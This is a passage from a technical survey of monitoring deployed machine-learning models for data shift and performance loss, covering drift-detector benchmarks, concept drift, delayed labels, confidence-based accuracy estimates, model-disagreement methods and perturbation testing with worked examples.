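where $P_0$ refers to the reference period and $P_t$ to now. Suppose a spam filter flags 90% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. When 20% of mail is spam, it flags 19.6% of all mail. If it later flags 37.2%, solving the equation gives a spam share of 40%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of a model's outputs changes if and only if the mix of correct answers changes. The proof assumes that every correct answer that occurs now also occurred in the reference data, and that the model's outputs distinguish between the answers. For example, if a spam filter flagged spam and legitimate mail at the same rate, a change in the share of spam would not affect how much mail it flagged. The model does not have to be accurate or unbiased, but a better model makes a change easier to detect.

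Outputs are convenient to monitor because a classifier with ten classes has only ten output scores, however large its inputs are. But they can mislead an operator who wrongly assumes label shift. For example, if spammers invent a kind of message that the filter classifies as legitimate, the share of mail it flags could fall while the amount of spam rises, and the operator would conclude that spam had decreased.

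### What the benchmarks found

Rabanser and colleagues ran an early large comparison of these methods. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and created ten kinds of shift. These included noise, rotation, an adversarial attack and the removal of images from one class. They varied the share of affected images, gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%.

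The best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to a classifier's output scores. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000, and it did well even when the shift was not label shift. The classifier two-sample test detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected faint noise only 10% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. When a shift affected just a tenth of the images, the method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

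These experiments compared fixed batches of images, whereas a deployed model receives a stream in which neighbouring inputs often resemble each other. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on drift detection without labels, but only ten described a detector that met their criteria, which included being explained clearly enough to implement. They tested seven of the ten detectors on 11 real-world data streams.

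Only one stream, a set of insect recordings with five abrupt changes, had known change points to score the detectors against. The score, called the mean time ratio, rewards long gaps between false alarms, short detection delays and few missed changes. D3, a form of classifier two-sample test, scored highest at 104.6, with about 20,700 inputs between false alarms, although it missed three of the five changes. BNDM, a detector based on a different statistical test, missed none of the changes but scored only 33.7, because it raised a false alarm about every 4,900 inputs. An operator who must not miss a change should prefer BNDM despite its lower score. Each result is the detector's best over many settings, and an operator who doesn't know when the changes happened can't choose settings this way.

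For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by retraining a classifier after every alarm and measuring its accuracy. This method tends to favour detectors that raise alarms often. The detector that ranked first on most streams by this measure was among the worst on the insect recordings. Another measure, accuracy gained per alarm, favoured detectors that rarely raised one.

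*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. Few real datasets have known change points, so the benchmark adds artificial changes. Most of the detectors track a model's errors, so they need correct answers. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best across the types of drift, and tuning the detectors on other datasets improved results over the default settings. However, the benchmark shuffles each dataset before adding the changes, to remove any drift already present. This also removes seasonal and daily cycles, so a detector might raise more false alarms in real use than it did here. Rankings like these can also depend on the classifier whose errors the detectors track. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), one error-based detector went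 from first to last of three when the classifier changed.

### Benign shifts

A correctly detected shift may still be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects taken from all around, with those from one side as the reference and those from the other side as the new data. Their method detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. They also detected a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

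As the sample grows, a test for exact equality will eventually detect differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Some harmless changes are predictable. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that classifies photographs of animals taken by day and by night. A batch of night photographs will always differ from a reference set that covers both, so a simple test would raise an alert every night. They propose giving the detector the context, here the lighting, so that it raises an alert only for differences that the context can't explain. This works for expected changes, but someone has to list them in advance.

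Another option is to ignore changes below a stated size. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance $\delta$. For a bank, they show that if bin $j$ has default rate $r_j$ and no share has moved by more than $\delta$, the average default rate can't have changed by more than $\delta\sum_j r_j$. With default rates of 1, 2, 5 and 12% in four bins and a tolerance of five points, the limit is one percentage point. Unlike the customary cut-offs, this limit connects the size of a shift to something the bank cares about. But it assumes that the default rate *within* each bin has stayed the same, which the bank can't check from the inputs.

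Labeling a few well-chosen inputs can help show whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the inputs that a two-sample classifier most confidently identifies as recent and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from benign shifts with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs. Other methods try to estimate the error rate without any new labels.

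### Why pure concept drift is invisible

The opposite failure is more serious. If the correct answers change while the inputs keep the same distribution, no statistic computed from the inputs can reveal the change.

The proof is short. Let $T=t(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ be any statistic computed from $n$ inputs. It may also use the model's outputs, since a frozen model's output depends only on its input. (If the model chooses its outputs partly at random, the argument still holds as long as it does so in the same way as before.) With an alert threshold $h$ and $P_X$ for the joint distribution of the inputs, the probability of an alert is

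$$\Pr(T>h)=\int \mathbf 1\big[t(x_1,\dots,x_n)>h\big]\,dP_X(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

This formula doesn't include the correct answers. Pure concept drift changes the correct answers but not $P_X$, so the probability of an alert stays the same. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alert 5% of the time. Suppose every correct answer in a yes-or-no task is reversed. A model that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time, but every metric described above behaves as it did before, no matter how many inputs are collected.

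In April 2026, Solozobov tested whether four monitoring metrics would change when loan outcomes changed, using 1.37 million loans that Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and computed the metrics for each of the following ten years. Two were stability indices, one for the features and one for the model's scores. The other two measured the model's uncertainty and the distribution of its confidence. He then reversed the recorded outcome, default or repayment, for 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward. Every metric in every year was exactly the same as with the original outcomes. If a quarter of the outcomes are reversed at random, a model that had been wrong on 20% of loans would be wrong on 35%.

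The result was guaranteed because the metrics never use the outcomes. Solozobov therefore presents it as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitoring software. It isn't independent evidence for the proof, which doesn't need such evidence.

The run without artificial changes is more informative about daily use. The stability index for the features was above 0.5 in every year from 2009 and reached 1.96 in 2018. The customary cut-off for rebuilding a model is at most half of that 0.5. From 2012, all four metrics were past their alert thresholds. When Solozobov added heavy noise to three features, the index for 2013 rose only from 1.89 to 1.94. An operator would see only one of those numbers and could hardly tell from it that something new had gone wrong. We can't say whether the earlier alerts were false alarms, because the results don't include the model's accuracy.

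Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models might reveal concept drift that the other metrics miss. The proof rules this out for frozen models when the input distribution stays the same, because disagreement is also computed from the inputs. Disagreement could help if one of the models were retrained on recent correct answers, but then the monitoring would require labels.

Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, which these metrics can detect. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit, which adds one enquiry to every record. People with three enquiries are now as safe as people with two used to be, so the model overestimates their risk. The jump in enquiries would show up clearly in a stability index, but the bank could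 not tell from the index alone whether its customers had become riskier or the enquiries had come to mean something else.

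## Passive monitoring of the model's errors

Once a bank knows which borrowers repaid, it can compare its model's predictions with the outcomes and average the prediction losses to estimate the model's current risk. This works for every kind of shift, including concept drift, because it uses the correct answers, or labels. But few operators get labels quickly and for every input.

### Scoring predictions against labels

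An operator usually wants the recent error rate, because errors from two years ago are a poor guide to today's. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe two standard ways to favour recent predictions. A sliding window averages the losses of the latest $W$ predictions. Exponential fading keeps a single running estimate and updates it with each new loss $\ell_t$:

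$$\hat R_t=\alpha\,\hat R_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_t$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, the estimate mostly reflects the last hundred or so predictions, and one new error raises it by just under a percentage point. The windowed estimate can jump when an old burst of errors leaves the window, whereas the faded estimate changes smoothly.

The error rate can rise even if the model treats each kind of input exactly as before. For example, the spam filter that flags 90% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail misclassifies 3.6% of messages when 20% of mail is spam, and 5.2% when 40% is spam. The increase in risk is real, but the filter is no worse at recognising either kind of mail. Prati and de Faria therefore track recall (here, the share of spam that the filter catches) and specificity (the share of legitimate mail that it lets through), which label shift alone does not change. In their experiments, a detector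 that used these rates raised no extra false alarms under label shift, while detectors that used the overall error rate did.

Recall is hard to measure for rare classes. If one input in 500 belongs to a class, a window of 100 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none, and recall for that class is then zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as 0 or 1, so the dashboard shows a sudden jump even though the model's performance hasn't changed.

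### Late, costly and missing labels

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for labels the "blind period". A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. Insurance and medical outcomes can take months or years.

The wait for labels adds directly to the detection delay. Suppose a model's error rate jumps on 1 March and labels take 60 days to arrive. The first label for a prediction made after the jump arrives on 30 April, and until then the measured error rate covers only earlier predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a detector that raises an alert when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the detector raised an alert soon after the degradation began. With delays of months to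 years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alert before the simulation ended.

The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. A bank learns of fraud when customers report it, but it can presume a payment is genuine only after enough time has passed without a report. An error rate based on the first week's labels would therefore mostly measure the model's performance on fraud.

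Some labels, such as a second reading of an X-ray, never arrive unless someone pays for them. With 100 randomly chosen labels and a true error rate of 10%, the estimated error rate has a standard error of three percentage points, and halving that takes four times as many labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method meant to use fewer labels. It estimates current losses by linking new inputs to earlier labeled ones. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the method requests labels for the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty. The loss calculated from each new label replaces the estimated loss for that input. Averaging the errors on these inputs alone would be misleading, because the method picks them for being uncertain.

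Labels are hardest to replace when the model's own decisions prevent anyone from seeing them. A bank, for example, finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply. The model approves 700, of whom 35 default, and rejects 300, of whom 200 would have repaid. The bank sees an error rate of 5% among the people it approved, but the error rate across all applicants is 23.5%.

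Now suppose an update makes the model too strict. It approves 600 people, of whom 24 default, and rejects 400, of whom 289 would have repaid. The observed error rate falls to 4% while the true rate rises to 31.3%. To discover this, the bank would have to lend to some people the model rejects and accept that some won't repay.

Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. If a model gives a payment a 30% chance of being fraudulent, they count it as 0.3 of a fraud and 0.7 of a genuine payment until the label arrives. On real data, this corrected the estimate of recall in some settings, but only partly corrected the estimates of precision and specificity. The bias depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

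### Averaging the model's confidence

An operator can take the same idea further and estimate the error rate with no new labels at all. Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the model's confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The average confidence $q_i$ over $n$ inputs is then the expected accuracy, and the estimated error rate is

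$$\hat R=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

Suppose a model makes five predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. These add up to 4, so the model should get about four of the five right, and the estimated error rate is 20%. A month later the confidences are 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. These add up to 3.5, so the estimate rises to 30%. In practice the sample has to be much larger, because a model that should get about four out of five right will often get three or five.

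NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, uses this approach under the name confidence-based performance estimation. It can also estimate precision and recall. If a spam filter flags a message with 90% confidence, the message counts as 0.9 of a correct flag and 0.1 of a false one. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) notes that the method can indicate that performance is falling, but not why or which groups of people are affected.

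The confidence of a neural network is usually too high before any correction. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that estimates from uncorrected confidences consistently exceeded the true performance. A common correction is temperature scaling. The network's raw scores for the possible answers, $z_i$, become probabilities through the softmax function, and temperature scaling first divides them by a number $T$:

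$$q_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_j$$

With two possible answers and raw scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% at $T=1$ and 82% at $T=2$. Li and colleagues choose the $T$ that makes average confidence equal accuracy on a labeled validation set from before deployment. A simpler correction is to take the difference between average confidence and accuracy on that set and subtract it from every later confidence.

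Both corrections can get the overall average right and still be wrong for each class. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are "healthy", with an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 92%. The other 10% are "diseased", with an average confidence of 51% and an accuracy of 60%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 88.8%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the share of "diseased" answers later rises to half, average confidence falls to 72% but accuracy falls only to 76%. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a separate correction for each class that the model predicts.

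### A learned confidence threshold

Another method, which Li and colleagues credit to Garg and colleagues, uses only the share of inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The operator chooses $t$ so that this share equals the model's accuracy on the validation inputs. The share of new inputs with confidence above $t$ is then the estimate of current accuracy.

For example, suppose ten validation predictions have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.55, and eight are correct. Eight of the confidences exceed 0.70, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.70. If six of the next ten predictions have confidences above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The eight validation predictions above the threshold don't have to be the eight correct ones, because the method only matches the number above the threshold to the number correct.

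The confidences don't have to be calibrated, so the operator can use other scores, such as one based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. But the method assumes that the share of inputs scoring above the threshold will keep matching the accuracy after the data change. If a new camera makes the model more confident but no more accurate, the estimated accuracy still goes up.

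Li and colleagues compared the methods on 197 shifts. Most were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and seven were sets of skin-lesion images from other institutions. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Same correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
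| Subtracting the gap | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| Learned threshold | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then threshold | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The thresholds did clearly better, and separate corrections helped every method. Even so, an average gap of three points is large for an operator who tolerates a drop of only five. These estimates would reveal a collapse in accuracy but could miss a drop just past the tolerance. They were also far less accurate than average in some conditions. When the test data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the average gap was 27.0 points with shared corrections and 21.7 with separate ones.

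### When the model is confident and wrong

Averaged confidences and thresholds both rely on the model becoming less confident when it makes more errors. A frozen model's confidence depends only on the inputs, so pure concept drift leaves that confidence unchanged, and the estimated error rate stays the same while the true one rises. Solozobov points out that confidence-based estimates usually become too optimistic under concept drift, when the operator most needs them to be accurate.

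When Solozobov simulated drift in about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift in every trial but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters can cause this kind of drift on purpose by making fraudulent payments look statistically like genuine ones.

A change in the inputs alone can also make a model overconfident. When its confidence is 80%, a model calibrated on one hospital's scanner might be right 80% of the time on that scanner but only 60% of the time on another hospital's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that carrying a correction over to new data is "an assumption, not a guarantee". They designed their method for changes in how images are taken, and warn against relying on it if the patient population or the meaning of the labels changes. For severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labeled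 sample. Labeling a few hundred randomly chosen inputs would be a sensible precaution for milder shifts too, since the operator can't tell from the confidences alone how severe a shift is.

### Disagreement between models

Training constrains a model's answers mainly on inputs like the training data, so two models can be equally accurate on those inputs and still disagree on others. A monitor can therefore look for a second model that does as well as the deployed one on the old data but contradicts it as often as possible on the new data. If such a model is easy to find, the old data give little reason to trust the deployed model's answers on the new data.

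Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains the second model directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes this model as a "critic" that learns to disagree with the deployed model on unlabeled new inputs. Detectron raises an alert if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on inputs from the old distribution. However, the operator needs the original training data and has to train models during deployment. Hospitals, for example, may not be allowed to keep this data.

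*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. It has three stages: train, calibrate and deploy.

In the training stage, the developer gives the model a last layer that turns each input into a probability distribution over sets of scores for the possible answers, instead of the single set an ordinary last layer produces. Sampling from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of the model. The deployed model's answer, $\bar y_i$, is the one with the highest probability averaged over the distribution.

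In the calibration stage, the developer draws a batch of $m$ held-out inputs from the ordinary data. For each input, the method samples $K$ sets of scores, turns each set into probabilities, and picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. This gives $K$ alternative sets of answers for the batch. The method then finds the share of inputs on which each set differs from the deployed model's answers, and keeps the largest share, called the maximum disagreement rate:

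$$\phi=\max_{1\le k\le K}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the answer to input $i$ in set $k$. Nguyen and colleagues use 5,000 sets of answers per batch and repeat the calculation for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 reference values of $\phi$.

In the deployment stage, the method computes $\phi$ for a batch of new inputs in the same way. It raises an alert if the result is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the reference values, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.10 and a tenth of the reference values are 24% or higher. If the most contrary set of answers to 50 new inputs differs from the model's on 14 of them, then $\phi$ is 28% and the method raises an alert. Even if the data haven't changed, about one batch in ten will produce an alert, so an operator who tests a batch every day should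 expect roughly 36 false alarms a year.

When D3M uses the standard softmax, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the deployed model's answer equals one minus the model's confidence in its own answer, so a batch with lower confidence tends to have a higher maximum disagreement rate. Unlike averaging confidences, D3M doesn't need them to be calibrated, because it compares this rate with reference values. But if the model stays confident while wrong, the sampled answers will mostly agree with it and D3M won't raise an alert.

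Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three harmful shifts. The heart-disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and then applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The second model was trained on CIFAR-10 and then applied to CIFAR-10.1, new photographs collected to match the originals closely. The third, a model for detecting cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, was applied to images from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected at a significance level of 0.10, with 10, 20 and 50 inputs per batch.

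| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Black-box shift detection | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |

The two-sample test measures a change in the data rather than in the model's performance, and its results show why the difference matters. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that a classifier can hardly tell them apart, and the test detected only 4% of batches of 50. D3M detected 74% and Detectron 83%. On the heart data, the test did best, at 98%, presumably because patients from different hospitals are easy to tell apart. It would probably have raised as many alerts even if the model had performed well on the new patients.

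D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely. With 50 patients per batch, it detected 69% of batches on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. Its average was lower with 20 patients than with 10. Larger batches helped, and with 200 inputs D3M detected at least 99% of batches in all three datasets.

These figures are probably somewhat better than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment until they had ten runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, and counted only those runs. An operator could also check the false-alarm rate before deployment. But the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shift, which an operator wouldn't have seen yet.

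Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to test whether D3M ignores a harmless change. They trained a model on older records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alerts compared with the other methods at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. Each batch had 200 patients. Batches of that size were enough for D3M to detect nearly every harmful shift in the other datasets, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the low number of alerts.

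A second test on the same records used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data. The model's performance dropped as the share of older patients grew. All the methods detected this shift, so D3M differed from the others only on the harmless shift.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. Even when this holds, the method can fail if the deployed model was poor to begin with. Two models that are each wrong on at most 2% of the old inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, but two that are wrong on 20% can disagree on up to 40%. Disagreement on the new inputs might not exceed such a high baseline, even if the deployed model has become worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

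The sampled versions can also share a mistake. Suppose the sickest patients at a hospital are always X-rayed with a portable machine, and every version of the model has learned to treat the look of portable images as a sign of illness. A clinic that uses the portable machine for everyone would get many wrong predictions, and all the versions would agree on them.

*When to Trust a PFN* tests another disagreement method, CALD, on a wider range of harmless shifts. CALD copies the deployed model and briefly retrains the copy's final layers to answer correctly on a small labeled set of old inputs while contradicting the deployed model on the new batch. These goals conflict when the new inputs resemble the old ones, which keeps the loss on the labeled set high. If the inputs differ, the copy can achieve both goals, so CALD raises an alert when the loss is unusually low.

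The study ran CALD on 14 shifts with two underlying models, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the better of the two models, CALD detected at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% for the seventh, the heart-disease data. Detection depended heavily on the choice of model, and the rate for the lymph-node images was 100% with one and 19% with the other.

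Results on the benign shifts were mixed. In a set of income data where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, CALD raised no alerts, while a monitor based on the model's highest class probability raised one for every batch. But CALD raised an alert for at least 98% of batches in a set of bank-marketing data. Accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points there, just under the cut-off, so an operator with a slightly lower tolerance would have wanted those alerts. A lower tolerance would not justify the alerts CALD raised for at least 92% of batches in the diabetes data, where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points.

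According to the study, some false alarms are unavoidable because a monitor without labels cannot locate the region where the model makes mistakes. Accuracy falls only if more inputs arrive in that region, but the monitor also reacts to other shifts in the data.

### Similar inputs with different answers

An operator can sometimes find evidence of errors in live traffic without using labels or the model's confidence. If two inputs are so similar that they must have the same correct answer, and the model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 200 similar pairs that the model answered differently, with no input in more than one pair. The model has then made at least 200 errors, so its error rate on the 10,000 inputs is at least 2%.

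Clemont, the monitor by Gupta and colleagues, looks for conflicting pairs, meaning two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other whose outputs are more than $\delta$ apart. They call a record of inputs and outputs robust if it contains no such pair. This definition covers only the inputs that the model received, whereas the usual definitions of robustness cover every input that it could receive. Once a record contains a conflicting pair, it can never become robust, so a yes-or-no verdict is of little use after the first conflict. The violation rate, which is the share of inputs with a conflict, is more informative.

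For small changes to pixels, Gupta and colleagues measure distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The limit is 8/255 of the brightness range for the CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For corruptions such as altered contrast, which change many pixels without changing what the picture shows, they compare embeddings from a separate network.

Searching the past inputs takes the most computation. The simplest method compares each new input with every earlier one, so the work per input grows with the length of the record. An index of past inputs speeds up the search, but rebuilding it after every input would be slow. Clemont rebuilds the index at intervals and checks the inputs since the last rebuild one by one.

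Checks take much longer for larger images. With one type of index, a check took about 6 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image, which has roughly 3,000 numbers. For an ImageNet image, which has about 150,000, a check took 38 seconds, or 0.6 seconds with 16 parallel threads. This required at least 65 gigabytes of memory, even though the record held only 10,000 images. A busy service would have to discard old inputs or store only a sample, and would then miss some conflicts.

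Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on the worst- and best-performing models from the RobustBench benchmark for each set of images. The table gives the violation rates.

| Images | Worst performer | Best performer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 18.6% |

Training for robustness clearly reduced conflicts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but even the best models still had many. These rates are much higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because Gupta and colleagues added attacks, in the form of altered copies of images, to the data that the passive monitor checked. They also ran the monitor on three datasets about people, such as applicants for credit, without adding any attacks. Models without fairness training had violation rates from zero to 55.4%, so natural data can also contain many conflicts.

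A model can have a low violation rate and still be inaccurate, because giving the same wrong answer to an image and its altered copy doesn't count as a violation. For example, a model that always answers "cat" would have a violation rate of zero.

The rate can even fall as conditions get worse. Gupta and colleagues found fewer violations at higher severity for most of the corruptions they measured with embeddings. They suspect that severe corruption moved the images so far from the originals that the monitor no longer treated them as similar. An operator can check for this by also tracking how many close pairs the traffic contains.

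## Active monitoring with simulated noise, corruption and rewording

A passive monitor that looks for similar inputs with different answers must wait for such pairs to arrive. An operator can get the same kind of evidence sooner by perturbing copies of recent inputs and running the deployed model on them. Many perturbations imitate changes that occur in ordinary use without an attacker.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulated 15 kinds of image damage, which they call corruptions. Most imitate familiar effects, such as random noise in low light, motion blur from a moving camera, blocky patterns from heavy file compression, frost on the lens, snow and fog.

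In tables, fields can go missing or change units. If a lender's partner starts sending monthly instead of annual income, every value it sends is a twelfth of what it should be. A tester can simulate this error by dividing the field by 12, and can simulate missing data by blanking the field in a growing share of records. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, cites Jenga, a framework for studying how data errors like these affect predictions.

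Text can contain typos, stray spaces and missing accents, and people may word the same question differently or put its sentences in another order. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool that applies 68 text perturbations, one at a time. Except for those that call a language model, the perturbations give the same output for the same random seed.

### One monitoring round

The operator draws a random sample of $n$ recent production inputs, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and makes copies with perturbation $c$ at several severities $s$, where severity 0 means no change. The copies then go through the whole deployed model, including any resizing step or spelling corrector, since these can remove a perturbation or make it worse. If the correct answers $y_i$ are available, the operator records the accuracy at each severity:

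$$A_t(c,s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f_t(c_s(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Each original needs only one label, because its copies have the same correct answer. With 15 perturbations at five severities, 500 labels are enough for 37,500 tests. If there are no labels, the operator can record the share of answers that change:

$$F_t(c,s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f_t(c_s(x_i))\neq f_t(x_i)\big]$$

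The operator plots either quantity against $s$ to get a severity curve and compares it with the baseline curve from release. A steeper curve can mean that the model has changed or that the inputs have. For example, this month's photographs might be darker than last year's, which would make any added noise more harmful. To find out which has changed, the operator runs the saved release version on the same perturbed inputs, as with a new attack.

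A chatbot's answer can change by chance, so monitoring it also requires sending the unmodified inputs twice to measure how often this happens. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) took about 99,000 pairs of inputs whose answers had failed a consistency check and ran each pair nine more times. Only 28% of the pairs failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in more than half.

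### What a changed answer shows

If the model's answer changes, it is wrong on the original or the copy, as with a conflicting pair in live traffic. The error rate on the copies is therefore at least $F$, the fraction of answers that change, minus the error rate on the originals. If 20% of answers change and the model is wrong on 5% of the originals, it is wrong on at least 15% of the copies.

A low rate of changed answers is much weaker evidence, since a model that always gives the same answer has a rate of zero. A model can also look stable because it barely uses the part of the input under test. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about pictures and included a condition with no picture. On a set of questions that lean towards reasoning, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% with the pictures and about 24% without them,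 so blurring the pictures could hardly lower its score much. On another set, MMBench, the same model lost 48 points without the pictures, so a steady score under blurring would be stronger evidence of robustness there. The same control works for tables. If a credit model gives nearly the same answers with the income field deleted, its stability under small errors in income is weak evidence of robustness.

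The rate of changed answers can also show instability that doesn't appear in accuracy, because answers that go from right to wrong are offset by others that go from wrong to right. When Tran swapped easily confused words in science questions, average accuracy barely moved, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

### A steeper curve behind stable accuracy

Suppose a haulage company uses a classifier to read traffic signs from cameras on its lorries. In September its engineers replace the classifier with a faster, compressed version. They label 1,000 recent photographs and add simulated fog to them at five levels of severity.

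| Fog severity | Accuracy at release | Accuracy in September | Answers changed at release | Answers changed in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 93% | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 91% | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 83% | 68% | 14% | 30% |
| 5 | 76% | 55% | 21% | 44% |

Passive metrics would give no warning in September. Accuracy on the original photographs is still 94%, and the photographs are as clear as those from the reference period, so tests for data shift detect no change. The model's average confidence on clear photographs may not have changed either. But the new version loses 15 points of accuracy at severity 3, where the old one lost six. Even without labels, the engineers would see that the share of changed answers had more than doubled at severity 2 and above.

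They can also estimate how much the change will reduce accuracy. If a share $p_s$ of photographs will have fog of severity $s$, the expected accuracy is $\sum_s p_s A(s)$. Suppose that in November 60% of photographs are clear, 20% have fog of severity 3 and 20% have fog of severity 4. Accuracy would then fall from 94% to 90.6% with the release version and to 85.8% with the new one. With a tolerance of five points, only the new version counts as degraded.

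In November, a test for data shift would raise an alert with either version, because it reacts to the fog. Tracking the model's errors would reveal the problem only after the foggy photographs had arrived and someone had labeled them. The severity curve gives the engineers about two months to undo the update.

In September, though, the curve is only a forecast. Ordinary risk hasn't risen yet, and a company whose lorries never drive in fog could reasonably keep the faster model. The example also assumes that simulated fog affects the classifier as real fog does. Cho and colleagues suggest a similar check for language models, which automatically tests for a significant rise in failures after a change to the model or its prompts, but they didn't try it on an actual sequence of updates. We don't yet know how much warning such checks give in live services.

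### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich created a standard way to summarise many severity curves in one number. They applied their 15 corruptions at five severities to photographs from the ImageNet collection. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

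$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac1{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

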